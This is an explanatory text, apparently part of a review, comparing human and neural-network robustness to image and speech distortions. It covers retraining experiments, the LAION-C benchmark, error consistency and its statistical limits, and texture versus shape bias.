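Dodge and Karam also found that networks trained on clean photographs put most of the heavily distorted dog photographs into one or two breeds. Networks trained on distorted photographs did this much less, so unfamiliarity with noise is a likely cause. Geirhos and colleagues considered drawing each answer at random in proportion to the network's scores, which spreads the answers out but sharply reduces accuracy.

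### Retraining on distorted images

To find out whether the networks' design or their training was at fault, Geirhos and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on distorted photographs. All used the ResNet-50 design, adapted to choose among 16 answers. A network trained on a single distortion beat people on that distortion by a large margin. The design was therefore good enough, at least for a distortion the developers knew about in advance.

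Training a network on one distortion hardly helped it with others. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise to people. But a network trained on either one was close to chance on the other. Training on more distortions did not solve the problem. One network was trained on everything in the set except uniform noise, and another on everything except salt-and-pepper noise. Each became accurate on all eight kinds of picture in its training, but scored only 11 to 14 percent on the missing kind. A network trained on the missing kind scored above 70 percent.

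This is the strongest early evidence of brittleness. Only the training differed, as in the invented example of two networks tested on noisy photographs, so a lack of information cannot explain the low score. Dodge and Karam's first experiment is weaker evidence because its retrained networks were still much less accurate than people, and a poor design might have been the reason.

The result is limited to one network design trained on about a fifth of ImageNet. The researchers left eidolons out of the training because they took too long to produce. They had no formal human data for salt-and-pepper noise, only an informal impression that people would do equally well on both kinds of noise. One could also object that the specialised network succeeded by learning the exact statistics of one kind of noise, which no observer could know beforehand. The human results for uniform noise answer this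 objection only if that noise was new to people as well.

### People's earlier experience of distortions

Dodge and Karam objected to the 2017 comparison, arguing that testing networks without any training on distorted images gives people an unfair advantage because people may have seen such images before.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that evolution and experience have exposed people to some distortions, such as fog and snow, but they doubt that this explains the gap in accuracy between people and networks. Many of the exact manipulations were new to the people tested. They point out that someone who has never stood in a shower of confetti can still recognise objects at a carnival parade. They think people are especially unlikely to have had extensive exposure to eidolons, yet people recognised eidolon-distorted objects far better than the networks did.

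The eidolon argument is weaker than it looks, because the distortion may not be entirely new to people. If it imitates the edge of vision, people see something similar whenever their eyes are open. A person who has never seen one exact pattern of noise can still have long practice with similar ones. Participants could also adapt during the experiment, since each session contained more than 1,000 pictures and used only one kind of distortion.

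In the retraining experiment, practice with eight kinds of picture did not prepare a network for a ninth. The experiment cannot show what a lifetime of varied practice would do. Researchers cannot raise people without any experience of rain to measure how much that experience helps, but they can give networks far more varied experience and then test them on a new kind of picture.

### New distortions for networks trained on the web

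Since about 2021, developers have trained many vision networks on hundreds of millions or billions of web images. These networks do much better on the usual tests of noise and blur. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that such scores no longer show that a network can handle the unexpected. The standard test, ImageNet-C, adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults to ImageNet photographs. Li and colleagues easily found pictures with the same faults in LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web images, so a network trained on LAION may have already trained on many such pictures.

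They designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web, each at five strengths. To check this, they measured how far the new pictures were from LAION, using a standard distance between image collections that is based on the features a network extracts. The distance was about 70, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also note that the new pictures are harder for networks, but this is weaker evidence, since a familiar distortion can be difficult too.

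Nineteen people completed 11,400 trials in a laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as in the 2018 study, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The practice pictures had different distortions, so that people would not adapt to the test distortions beforehand. The researchers tested 58 vision models on the same 16-category task. The table compares people with EVA-G, a large network that had the highest overall score of the models. Its figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths of distortion.

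| Distortion | What it does | Average person | Best person | EVA-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of similar colour | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent vertical strokes | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks of the picture sideways and separates the colours | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 |
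| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with circles, stars and squares | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | Covers the picture with small patches of other photographs | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |
| Overall | | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 |

EVA-G beat even the best people overall, reversing the 2018 result. Haste cannot explain this because people had longer to view the images. Choosing the best of 58 models cannot explain it either, because the lead is more than 30 points on some distortions. General-purpose models also did well. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that answers in text, scored 54.1 percent, above the average person. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, an older kind of network, scored 19.9 percent, far below people.

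EVA-G's entire lead over the best people comes from the checkerboards, shapes and stickers, where it averages 77 percent accuracy and they average 47. On the mosaics, vertical lines and glitches, it averages 58 percent, compared with 64 for the best people and 55 for the average person. At the strongest level of vertical lines, people outperformed every model.

Li and colleagues suspect that the models' success with covered objects comes partly from the background. Even the weakest level of stickers hides about two thirds of the object, and the strongest hides more than 90 percent, but a patch of sea between the stickers could still suggest a boat or a fish. The EVA models' training may also have helped, because they learned partly by filling in hidden parts of images, which is similar to recognizing an object behind stickers. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a BEiT-v2 network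 that learned in a similar way scored 43.8 percent on stickers and only 11.8 percent on shapes.

It is therefore unclear how much exposure either people or models had to the distortions. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, but with about 300 pictures for each, they could have adapted somewhat. The models had no such practice. Still, something in their much broader training seems to have made them better at handling unfamiliar pictures. Training the 2018 networks on eight kinds of picture did not have this effect.

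### Fine-tuning as a test of the remaining information

When both people and models do badly on a distorted picture, the distortion may have removed the information needed to recognize the object. To test this, Li and colleagues took another large network, a vision transformer trained on LAION and ImageNet, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on more than 336,000 pictures with the new distortions. They then tested it on photographs outside that training set.

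| Distortion | Accuracy before fine-tuning (%) | Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| No distortion | 99.8 | 99.2 |

The pictures contained a lot of information that the network had not been using. At the strongest level of vertical lines, its accuracy rose from 19.4 percent to 90.0 percent. The original network was brittle under most of these distortions by the definition used here, even though it scored higher overall than the best people.

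The fine-tuned network's accuracy gives only a lower limit on the information that remained in the images. It scored 47.7 percent on the strongest mosaics, and nobody knows whether a better network could score higher. Li and colleagues also think fine-tuning probably taught the network to use features that people would not. If it learned to label boats from scraps of water, the picture contained enough information to choose the right label, but perhaps not enough to recognise the boat itself. We could then call a network that mislabels the picture brittle at labelling, but to call it brittle at recognising objects we would need a test in which the background provides no clues.

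The same reasoning applies to people. They averaged 34.3 percent on the geometric shapes, while EVA-G scored 81.0 percent without special training, so the pixels evidently held information that people did not use. Whether people count as brittle depends on how much of that information remained after processing by the eye and how much they would improve with practice, neither of which the experiment measured.

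More recent comparisons have often reused older human data. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026) compares 18 networks with human answers from two existing collections, one of them with about 85,000 trials. Xu and colleagues tested 31 models, some of them trained on web images, against existing human answers for 14 sets of distorted pictures. These sets include noise, blur and low contrast, the distortions most likely to appear in web training images. High accuracy on them is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for web-trained models than for networks trained only on ImageNet.

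*DistortBench* (2026) reports new human data on a different task, in which people and vision-language models had to name the distortion itself, out of 27 types. When a noise-removal program had smoothed a picture too much, people identified the distortion 83.3 percent of the time, while the models averaged 26.2 percent. People were always right on ordinary blur but only 37.5 percent of the time on white noise. These figures are imprecise because they come from three people and 256 pictures, or roughly nine per type. They still suggest that naming a distortion is a separate ability from recognising an object through it, since people in the earlier experiments coped well with noise.

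### Speech in noise

Speech recognition has followed a similar course. The University of Zurich's article *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* says that before 2020, researchers typically assumed people were far better at it than machines. *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared native British English listeners with several systems. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it matched them. The other systems did worse than people. In this case the machine had more exposure than the people, since Whisper large-v3 was trained on more than 500 years of speech.

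Comparisons between people and networks also depend on which people take part. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (Aldholmi, 2026) tested listeners and the speech recognizer Whisper on Arabic sentences mixed with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. At the lowest noise level, sighted listeners with normal hearing got 95 percent of the words right and Whisper got more than 90 percent. At the highest, the same listeners scored 60 percent and Whisper 55 percent, and the overall difference between them was not statistically significant. Blind listeners still scored 85 percent at that level, while listeners with hearing loss, who had taken out their hearing aids, fell to 25 percent. Each group had only 10 to 20 people, but the differences among people were much larger than the difference between Whisper and the typical listener. Those with hearing loss probably scored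 low largely because of a difference in input, since their ears pass on a poorer signal.

In *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) manipulated speech recordings in several classic ways and compared the performance of several speech networks with published human results. For many of the manipulations, the networks' performance curves had the same shape as the human ones. For example, people can still follow speech well when it is cut into pieces of up to 50 milliseconds and each piece is played backwards, and the networks tolerated reversal of pieces about as long.

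The exception was speech played at nearly three times its normal speed. People find it hard to follow, but they understand much more if the experimenter inserts short silences that bring the recording back to its original length. None of the networks recovered, and their accuracy fell steadily as the silences grew longer. Because the silences remove no speech, and a simple program could delete them to restore the speeded-up recording, the extra loss of accuracy reflects brittleness rather than a lack of information.

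Adolfi and colleagues think the networks fail because of their design and that different training would not fix this. They did not test this by retraining the networks, which were older than Whisper. There is reason for caution about their prediction because, on the same-different task, designs that had seemed incapable succeeded when trained with a new method.

### What accuracy curves leave open

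The size of a drop in accuracy can be misleading. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, people and models had to recover what someone was saying in the background while another person spoke in the foreground. As the background voice became quieter, the average accuracy of three hired listeners fell from 98.5 percent to 15.5 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 62.5 percent to 15.6 percent. People's larger drop, 83 points against the model's 47, doesn't show that they are more fragile, because they started out far more accurate and the voice may have been too faint by the end for anyone to make out. Comparing accuracy at the same level of degradation avoids this problem.

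The strengths of different distortions have no common scale. Noise is measured by a range of pixel values, blur by a width in pixels and rotation by an angle, so it isn't obvious how much blur equals a given amount of noise. A claim such as "this network tolerates blur better than noise" therefore depends on which strengths the experimenter chose.

Averages have the same weakness because they depend on which distortion strengths are tested. On the luminance checkerboards, the vision transformer scored above 90 percent at the four weaker levels and 56.6 percent at the strongest, for the average of 88 percent in the table. Testing only the strongest level would have made the network look much less robust. Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or one particular network would be at chance. This is a sensible way to cover the full range, but it also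 affects the averages. These choices might change the overall ranking, but they don't change which observer is more accurate at a given strength.

Adolfi and colleagues partly solve the problem for sound by measuring how concentrated a recording's energy is in time and in frequency. These two measurements form a map with ordinary speech near the middle. The map shows how far each manipulation moves a recording from ordinary speech, though manipulations that move it equally far need not make it equally hard to understand. Researchers have also placed distorted images on a scale by how difficult people find them.

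Two observers can also be equally accurate while relying on different features and failing on different pictures. Geirhos and colleagues showed this by adding more noise to the pictures for people than to those for the networks, so that both scored about the same. At around 46 percent accuracy, the pictures for people had more than three times as much noise as those for any of the networks. With little or no noise, people and networks made similar confusions between categories. As the noise increased, their accuracy still matched but their confusions diverged sharply, mainly because the networks favoured a few categories.

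Kim, Chernyak and colleagues found a similar result for speech in *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise*. Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners, but its transcripts differed substantially from theirs, especially in louder noise. In Patman and Chodroff's experiment, people who missed part of a sentence tended to write a fragment, while Whisper tended to fill the gap with fluent but wrong words. Both count as errors, but a reader can see that a fragment is incomplete and has no such sign that a fluent sentence is wrong.

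## Whether people and networks fail on the same images

Two observers who each name 80 percent of pictures correctly may miss the same pictures or almost entirely different ones. To tell these cases apart, researchers compare the observers' answers picture by picture. Most now use a measure called error consistency (κ), which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced in *Beyond accuracy*. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure how well two raters agree.

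### Agreement beyond chance

The calculation starts with the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong. That share is misleading by itself, because accurate observers agree on most pictures even if they use different methods. Two observers who are each right on 95 of 100 pictures must agree on at least 90 of them, even if they never get the same one wrong.

Researchers therefore work out how often the two would agree if their errors were unrelated. Observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would both be right with probability p₁p₂ and both wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so

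expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, as a fraction of the most there could be:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A κ of 1 means the observers miss exactly the same pictures, and a κ of 0 means they agree no more often than by chance. If κ is negative, they tend to miss different pictures.

Suppose a person and a network each get 80 of 100 pictures right, and on 84 pictures they are either both right or both wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the expected agreement would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. They both miss 12 pictures, compared with about 4 if their errors were unrelated, and each misses 8 that the other gets right.

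Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a way to interpret κ. In their model, the network copies the person's result, right or wrong, on a share c of the images. On the rest, it is right or wrong independently, with the same accuracy as the person. The total agreement is then c + (1 − c) × expected agreement, so the formula gives κ = c. For example, κ would be 0.5 if the network copied the person's result on half the images.

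### How unequal accuracy limits κ

The copying interpretation is straightforward only if the two accuracies are equal. Suppose one observer is right on 95 of 100 pictures and the other on 60. Even if the better observer's 5 errors all fall among the other's 40, the two observers still disagree on 35 pictures, so agreement cannot exceed 0.65. The expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.59. The highest possible κ is therefore (0.65 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or about 0.15.

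Klein and colleagues prove that if one observer makes no errors, κ is zero whatever the other does. This is a problem for the 2020 paper's claim that zero error consistency implies different strategies. Two people could recognise objects in the same way, but if one had sharper eyes and never made a mistake, their κ would be zero.

Klein and colleagues recommend comparing several networks with people on pictures that people get right about half the time. The formula then gives the share of copied results for every network, whatever its accuracy. A very accurate network still cannot score high, because it makes too few errors to copy many human ones. If people are right half the time and the network is right 95 percent of the time, κ cannot exceed 0.1.

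### Early comparisons of people and networks

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to 16 standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Most of the human answers came from an earlier experiment in which ten people had the same short viewing time and number of categories as in the 2018 comparison of distortions. The pictures included line drawings, silhouettes and "cue-conflict" images, such as the cat with an elephant's skin.

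On the cue-conflict images, the average κ was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, had a slightly higher κ with people, 0.080. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet were more consistent with people on silhouettes, but not on cue-conflict images or line drawings.

The networks were very consistent with each other. The highest κ, 0.793, was between two networks with 18 and 121 layers. The researchers also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that its developers had called the best current model of the part of the primate brain that identifies objects. Its κ was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50, which has no feedback connections.

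Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. This seems right for cue-conflict images, which people classify mostly by shape and many networks by texture. The appropriate standard for consistency is the human figure of 0.331 rather than 1, because people guess and have lapses of attention, so even two people using identical methods would not miss exactly the same pictures. The researchers point out that high consistency is weaker evidence of a shared strategy than low consistency is of different strategies. For example, two sorting programs can put every list in the same order using quite different steps.

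Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger comparison in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They tested 90 people and 52 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures, with 85,120 human trials. Twelve of the sets came from the 2018 comparison, but the researchers had to collect new human answers for them because the original participants had not all seen the same pictures.

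The best networks now matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets, but people still agreed with each other about which pictures were hard far more than they agreed with networks. On 12 sets, including noise, low contrast and rotation, more accurate networks were no more consistent with people. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures), a network's accuracy predicted its consistency with people almost perfectly. On sketches, a few networks trained on hundreds of millions of images were the first to be more consistent with people than with standard networks.

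Part of this split may come from how κ is calculated, because the highest κ a network can reach rises as its accuracy gets closer to that of people. On the five sets where consistency rose, people were more accurate than the networks, so improvement raised this limit. On the other 12 sets, the better networks had already passed human accuracy, so further improvement lowered it. The researchers did not separate this effect from a real change in how the networks recognise objects.

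### Shared training and shared errors

Geirhos and colleagues suggested in 2021 that networks make the same errors because they learn the same shortcuts from the same pictures. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training images but not elsewhere. If they are right, two networks with different designs trained on the same pictures should agree more than two networks with the same design trained on different pictures. The researchers compared a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with VGG-16, which was also trained on ImageNet, and with a second ResNet-50 trained on pictures whose textures had been replaced by the styles of paintings.

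| Pictures | κ with a different design, same training images | κ with the same design, different training images |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Painting-style images | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Line drawings | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Cue-conflict images | 0.59 | 0.27 |

The prediction held on all five sets, although only barely on silhouettes. Two networks with the same design and the same input pixels can therefore have low consistency because they learned to use different features in training. The low consistency between people and networks could have the same cause, since no person learned to see from ImageNet. It does not have to reflect a deep difference between brains and artificial networks.

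The amount of training data does not explain everything, however. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, came closest to people overall. Noisy Student, trained on a comparable 300 million images, was very accurate on the altered pictures but had poor consistency with people. To test whether better labels were the reason, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on labels CLIP had produced, but it became no more robust. Training a ResNet-50 with CLIP's method didn't work either. They concluded that CLIP's training method and its transformer design matter in combination.

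### How many pictures a comparison needs

A few pictures can change κ considerably, and most early studies reported it without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues, who include two of the measure's three inventors, estimate the margin by bootstrapping. They draw pictures at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until they have a new set of the same size, and then calculate κ for that set. They repeat this thousands of times, and the range of the middle 95 percent of the results gives the margin.

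With a true κ of 0.5 and 400 pictures, the margin spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the difference the 2021 study found between people and networks. That study used between 160 and 640 pictures for each strength of each distortion. The estimates also tend to be too low when observers are almost always right or wrong, because many of the random sets then contain no errors or only errors for one observer.

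Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 data with this method. The gap between people and networks remained, since averaging over many conditions makes the scores more stable. The ranking of networks was much less certain, because every network's margin overlapped with its neighbours'. They found the same problem in Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks partly by how closely their errors resemble people's. A version of CLIP came first, but any of the top ten could have been second.

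They recommend at least 1,000 pictures per observer and accuracy of around 75 percent, never above 90. The 2020 cue-conflict comparison had 1,280 trials per observer, so its result is fairly secure in this respect, but the line drawings and silhouettes had only 160.

Using more pictures does not remove the effect of unequal accuracy on κ. Klein and colleagues show that in the 2021 data people usually had similar accuracies, while networks' accuracies often differed greatly from people's. Some of the gap in κ was therefore to be expected from accuracy alone.

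### Newer and more accurate networks

Li and colleagues, whose LAION-C test showed the best networks overtaking people on unfamiliar distortions, also calculated κ between people and networks. It ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for networks from 2021. They conclude that networks have become more accurate without becoming more human-like, and they call the new strategies "super-human". The networks probably use many clues at once.

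This conclusion is plausible, but κ is poor evidence for it on some distortions. On the luminance checkerboards, the best network overall was right 97.2 percent of the time and the average person 53.1 percent. At those accuracies, κ over all pictures could not exceed about 0.06, even if people also missed every picture the network got wrong. The mosaics allow a fairer comparison, because the average person scored 50.8 percent and the network 48.8 percent. A low κ there would be good evidence that people and the network find different pictures hard.

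### Which wrong answer the observers give

Error consistency depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong. If a person and a network both fail to recognise a bear, the score is the same whether both say "cat" or one says "cat" and the other "book". Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, use a multiple-choice exam to illustrate the difference. Two students who get the same questions wrong may simply have found them hard, but if they keep choosing the same wrong answers, they may share a misunderstanding.

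Their measure, misclassification agreement, uses only the pictures that both observers miss:

MA = (q − e) / (1 − e)

Here q is the share of the pictures both observers get wrong on which they give the same wrong label. The chance level e comes from how often each observer uses each label on those pictures. If a person and a network both miss 40 pictures and give the same wrong label on 16, q is 0.4. If e is 0.1, the misclassification agreement is (0.4 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or about 0.33.

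The two measures can differ considerably. A network might miss the same pictures as people because those pictures are hard for anyone, but give unrelated wrong answers. Another might rarely miss the same pictures as people, but give the same wrong answer when it does. Misclassification agreement needs many shared errors, though, and in the earlier example with 80 percent accuracy, only 12 of every 100 pictures would count towards it.

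### Comparing errors at matched difficulty

Averaging over all strengths of a distortion mixes pictures that people recognise easily with pictures that nobody can recognise. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu and colleagues instead sorted distortions by how far they lower human accuracy. They used 31 networks and 14 of the 17 sets from the 2021 study, with four people for each strength of each distortion.

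They first convert each person's accuracy a into a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), because accuracies near 100 percent bunch together and logits spread them out. The score for a distortion at a given strength is then

Δ = (mean logit with distortion − mean logit without) / (standard deviation without)

Without distortion, the mean logit was 2.14 (about 89 percent accuracy) and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that brought everyone down to 50 percent, where the logit is 0, would score −2.14 / 0.28, or about −7.6. This scale gives different distortions a common unit. For example, a certain level of blur was about as hard for people as a certain level of a filter that keeps only fine detail, though the resulting pictures look very different.

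The researchers fitted overlapping bell curves to the scores and found four groups. They call distorted pictures out-of-distribution (OOD) for people to the extent that people find them harder than clean ones.

| Range | Human accuracy | How closely network families matched human errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Close to that on clean pictures | Not ranked |
| Near-OOD | Moderately lower | Vision-language models and convolutional networks ahead of vision transformers |
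| Far-OOD | Much lower | Vision-language models and vision transformers ahead of convolutional networks |
| Extreme-OOD | At chance | Excluded |

The vision-language models were networks such as CLIP and BLIP, which learn from captioned images. The researchers ranked the networks by averaging each one's error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then dividing by the same average computed between people. A score of 1 would mean the network matched people as well as people matched each other.

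No network came close to the human level of misclassification agreement overall, though several approached it under mild distortions. When people and networks both misclassify a slightly distorted image, the same misleading detail seems to lead some of them to the same wrong answer. Under strong distortions, the errors of convolutional networks had little in common with those of people, and their κ fell almost to zero for blur and noise.

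The human results help to explain why the ranges differ. Under mild distortions, people mostly missed the same pictures, which suggests that the pictures themselves caused the errors. As distortions grew stronger, people's errors differed more from person to person. Low contrast was unusual because people still agreed strongly about which pictures they could recognise but rarely gave the same wrong label, probably because they could only guess what very faint pictures showed.

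Xu and colleagues attribute the change in ranking to the features each family of networks uses. Convolutional networks rely heavily on texture, which mild distortions leave partly intact. Since texture and shape usually go together, these networks could often reach the same answers as people by different means. Strong distortions destroy the texture, which gives vision transformers an advantage because they depend on it less.

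Differences in accuracy might also account for some of the change. Matching distortions by human difficulty holds human accuracy fixed, but each network can still be much more or less accurate than people. The transformers were often highly accurate on easy pictures, which limits their κ with people, who made more mistakes. Convolutional networks often fell well below human accuracy on hard pictures, which limits their κ too. Dividing by the agreement between people does not correct for this. A stricter test would compare networks and people on pictures where both are about equally accurate.

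The families differ in training data as well as design. Most of the convolutional networks and transformers learned from ImageNet, while the vision-language models learned from much larger collections of captioned images. The transformer group also includes EfficientNet, which researchers usually classify as a convolutional network. The finding that rankings change with difficulty is therefore more secure than any claim about which design is responsible.

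### Errors that run in one direction

An observer may often mistake cats for dogs but almost never mistake dogs for cats. Error consistency and misclassification agreement are not designed to detect this kind of asymmetry. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) measures it in the human and network answers from the 2018 experiment.

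For each pair of categories, they compared how often an observer mistook the first for the second with how often the reverse happened. If an observer labels 10 percent of cats as dogs and 2 percent of dogs as cats, the difference is 0.08. They define the breadth of the asymmetry as the share of pairs with any difference, and its strength as the average size of the difference among those pairs.

| Observers | Breadth | Strength |
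|---|---|---|
| People | 0.712 | 0.042 |
| All networks | 0.535 | 0.141 |
| Networks trained on one distortion | 0.503 | 0.030 |
| Networks trained on a mixture of noise distortions | 0.583 | 0.025 |

People had weak asymmetries across many pairs, while the networks as a whole had strong ones across fewer pairs. This fits the earlier finding that networks favoured a few answers, such as "bottle", for heavily distorted pictures. The networks' favoured answers changed with the distortion more than people's did. Training on distorted pictures made the networks' asymmetries weaker than the human ones but did not spread them across as many pairs. These networks had overall asymmetry scores similar to people's, even though their errors had a different pattern.

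Caglar and colleagues also examined 15 newer networks. Those ranked most human-like on error consistency, including a version of CLIP, had a breadth of 0.495, compared with 0.923 for people on the same pictures. A network can therefore score relatively well on κ and still have a pattern of confusions unlike that of people.

The result for breadth is less secure than that for strength. Even a tiny difference between the two directions counts towards breadth, so an observer with more errors or more trials tends to show asymmetries in more pairs. The researchers found that individual people had lower breadth than people pooled together, and traced this to the smaller number of trials. Strength did not have this problem. Each person's average strength was between 0.024 and 0.043, while the averages for the standard networks and a group of networks trained on distorted pictures were between 0.121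 and 0.154.

The researchers also asked whether these patterns are related to how well a system copes with distortion. They estimated how much information about the correct category an observer's answers must keep to hold errors to a given level. In the real data, differences in accuracy explained most of the relationship between asymmetry and this trade-off between information and error. In simulations with accuracy held constant, broad, weak asymmetries were associated with a more efficient trade-off, and concentrated ones with a less efficient one. It is not yet clear whether this holds for real people and networks.

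### Low consistency and brittleness

If a network is about as accurate as people on a large set of pictures but agrees with them much less than they agree with each other, the network and people must differ systematically. Random lapses by people cannot explain the gap, because these lapses also lower the agreement between people. The difference could be in features, input or some other part of the processing.

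None of this establishes brittleness. κ compares two observers and has the same value whichever comes first, and researchers can calculate it even on unaltered photographs.

An invented example shows how misleading κ can be as a measure of robustness. People recognise 60 of 100 distorted pictures. Network A recognises 95, and people also miss the 5 it gets wrong. Network B recognises 60, but it misses 18 that people recognise and recognises 18 that people miss. The κ with people is about 0.15 for network A and 0.25 for network B. B is therefore more human-like by this measure, even though A recognises every picture that people do.

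High consistency does not rule out brittleness either. Two convolutional networks can have a κ above 0.7 because both depend on the same texture and fail when noise destroys it. Their agreement is then falsely reassuring, and the second network is little use for catching the first one's errors. Low consistency between a person and a network can be an advantage, because each may correctly classify images that the other gets wrong.

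The individual answers used to calculate κ are better evidence than κ itself. If people recognise a distorted picture that the network gets wrong, the picture probably contained enough information to name the object, although people occasionally guess correctly by luck. If the network also recognised the clean version, the distortion caused its error. Many such pictures would be direct evidence that the network is brittle under that distortion. In the example, there would be none for network A and up to 18 for network B.

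## Giving networks an input or training closer to human experience

Firestone's proposal to give machines the same limits as people can apply to a network's training as well as its input. If the gap between people and networks shrinks after such a change, part of that gap was not a fixed weakness of networks.

Researchers can restrict a network's input at test time, for example by blurring each image before the trained network receives it. In the two-stage description, this changes the early stage e but not the learned stage d. They can also alter the training images and then test the network on ordinary ones, which changes d instead.

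Restricting a network's input without changing its training makes its errors harder to interpret. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* uses a network to model rats and blurs the test images to match their poor eyesight. The blurred images are also unlike those the network was trained on, so if it does badly, the reason could be the missing detail or the unfamiliar blur. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016) traced much of networks' trouble with blurry images to their sharp training sets. People have had years to learn to use the signal their eyes provide, so a fair imitation of human vision usually requires changing the network's training too.

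### Texture and shape

A change in training images can have a large effect on which features a network uses. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 cue-conflict images such as the cat with an elephant's skin. They used style transfer, in which a program repaints one picture with the textures of another. They started only from pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. Ten people and the four networks then named each image, and the researchers calculated

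shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9 percent, ResNet-50 scored 22.1 percent, and the other networks scored between 17.2 and 42.9 percent. The score leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

The instructions were neutral, so people might have assumed that the question was about shape. But another ten people who were told to ignore the shape and name the texture still showed a substantial shape bias. How people understood the task therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

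Networks may prefer texture because texture is enough for the task they learn. Geirhos and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with versions that could use only small patches of an image. They trained and tested each network on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then did the same with photographs repainted in the style of random paintings. Repainting removes the usual textures but mostly keeps the shapes. The table shows how often the right label was among each network's top five.

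| Largest patch the network could use | Ordinary photographs (%) | Restyled photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No set limit (ResNet-50) | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| 33 pixels wide | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| 17 pixels wide | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| 9 pixels wide | 70.0 | 10.0 |

Patches 9 pixels wide are too small to show the shape of most objects, yet they were enough for 70 percent accuracy on ordinary photographs. A network trained on such photographs has little need to learn shapes.

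After training on the restyled photographs, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81 percent. The network's design and the test images were the same as before, so the preference for texture came from the training images. The retrained network also did better on noise, low contrast and most of the other distortions in the test, though it had not been trained on any of them. It did worse on blur, perhaps because paintings contain many sharp edges.

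However, a strong shape bias did not guarantee robustness. On ImageNet-C, the network trained only on restyled photographs had an error score of 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7. A network trained on both restyled and ordinary photographs did best, with 69.3. The variety of the training images may have mattered as much as the preference for shape.

### What the eye delivers

Blur is part of human visual experience, unlike restyled photographs. Vision scientists describe what blur removes in terms of spatial frequency, which is how often a pattern of light and dark repeats across a given distance. A picket fence with 30 pale slats and 30 dark gaps across a photograph has a frequency of 30 cycles per image. If the photographer steps back until twice as much fence fits in the picture, the frequency doubles to 60. Any image is a sum of such patterns at many frequencies. Low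 frequencies carry broad forms, such as the outline of a cat, while high frequencies, which blur weakens most, carry fine detail, such as its fur.

Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, point out that much of what people see at any moment is blurry or low in resolution. The eye's receptors are densest at the centre of gaze and thin out steeply towards the edges, so people move their eyes several times a second to bring objects into the sharp central region. Things nearer or farther than the point of focus are also blurred. The photographs used to train networks, however, are mostly sharp.

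Infants see poorly even at the centre of gaze. Newborns have an acuity of about 20/400, according to an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence of blurry to clear images* (Jang and Tong, 2021). At that acuity, a newborn has to be 20 feet away to make out what an adult with normal sight can make out from 400 feet. Acuity approaches the adult level within the first year.

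### Blurred pictures first, sharp pictures later

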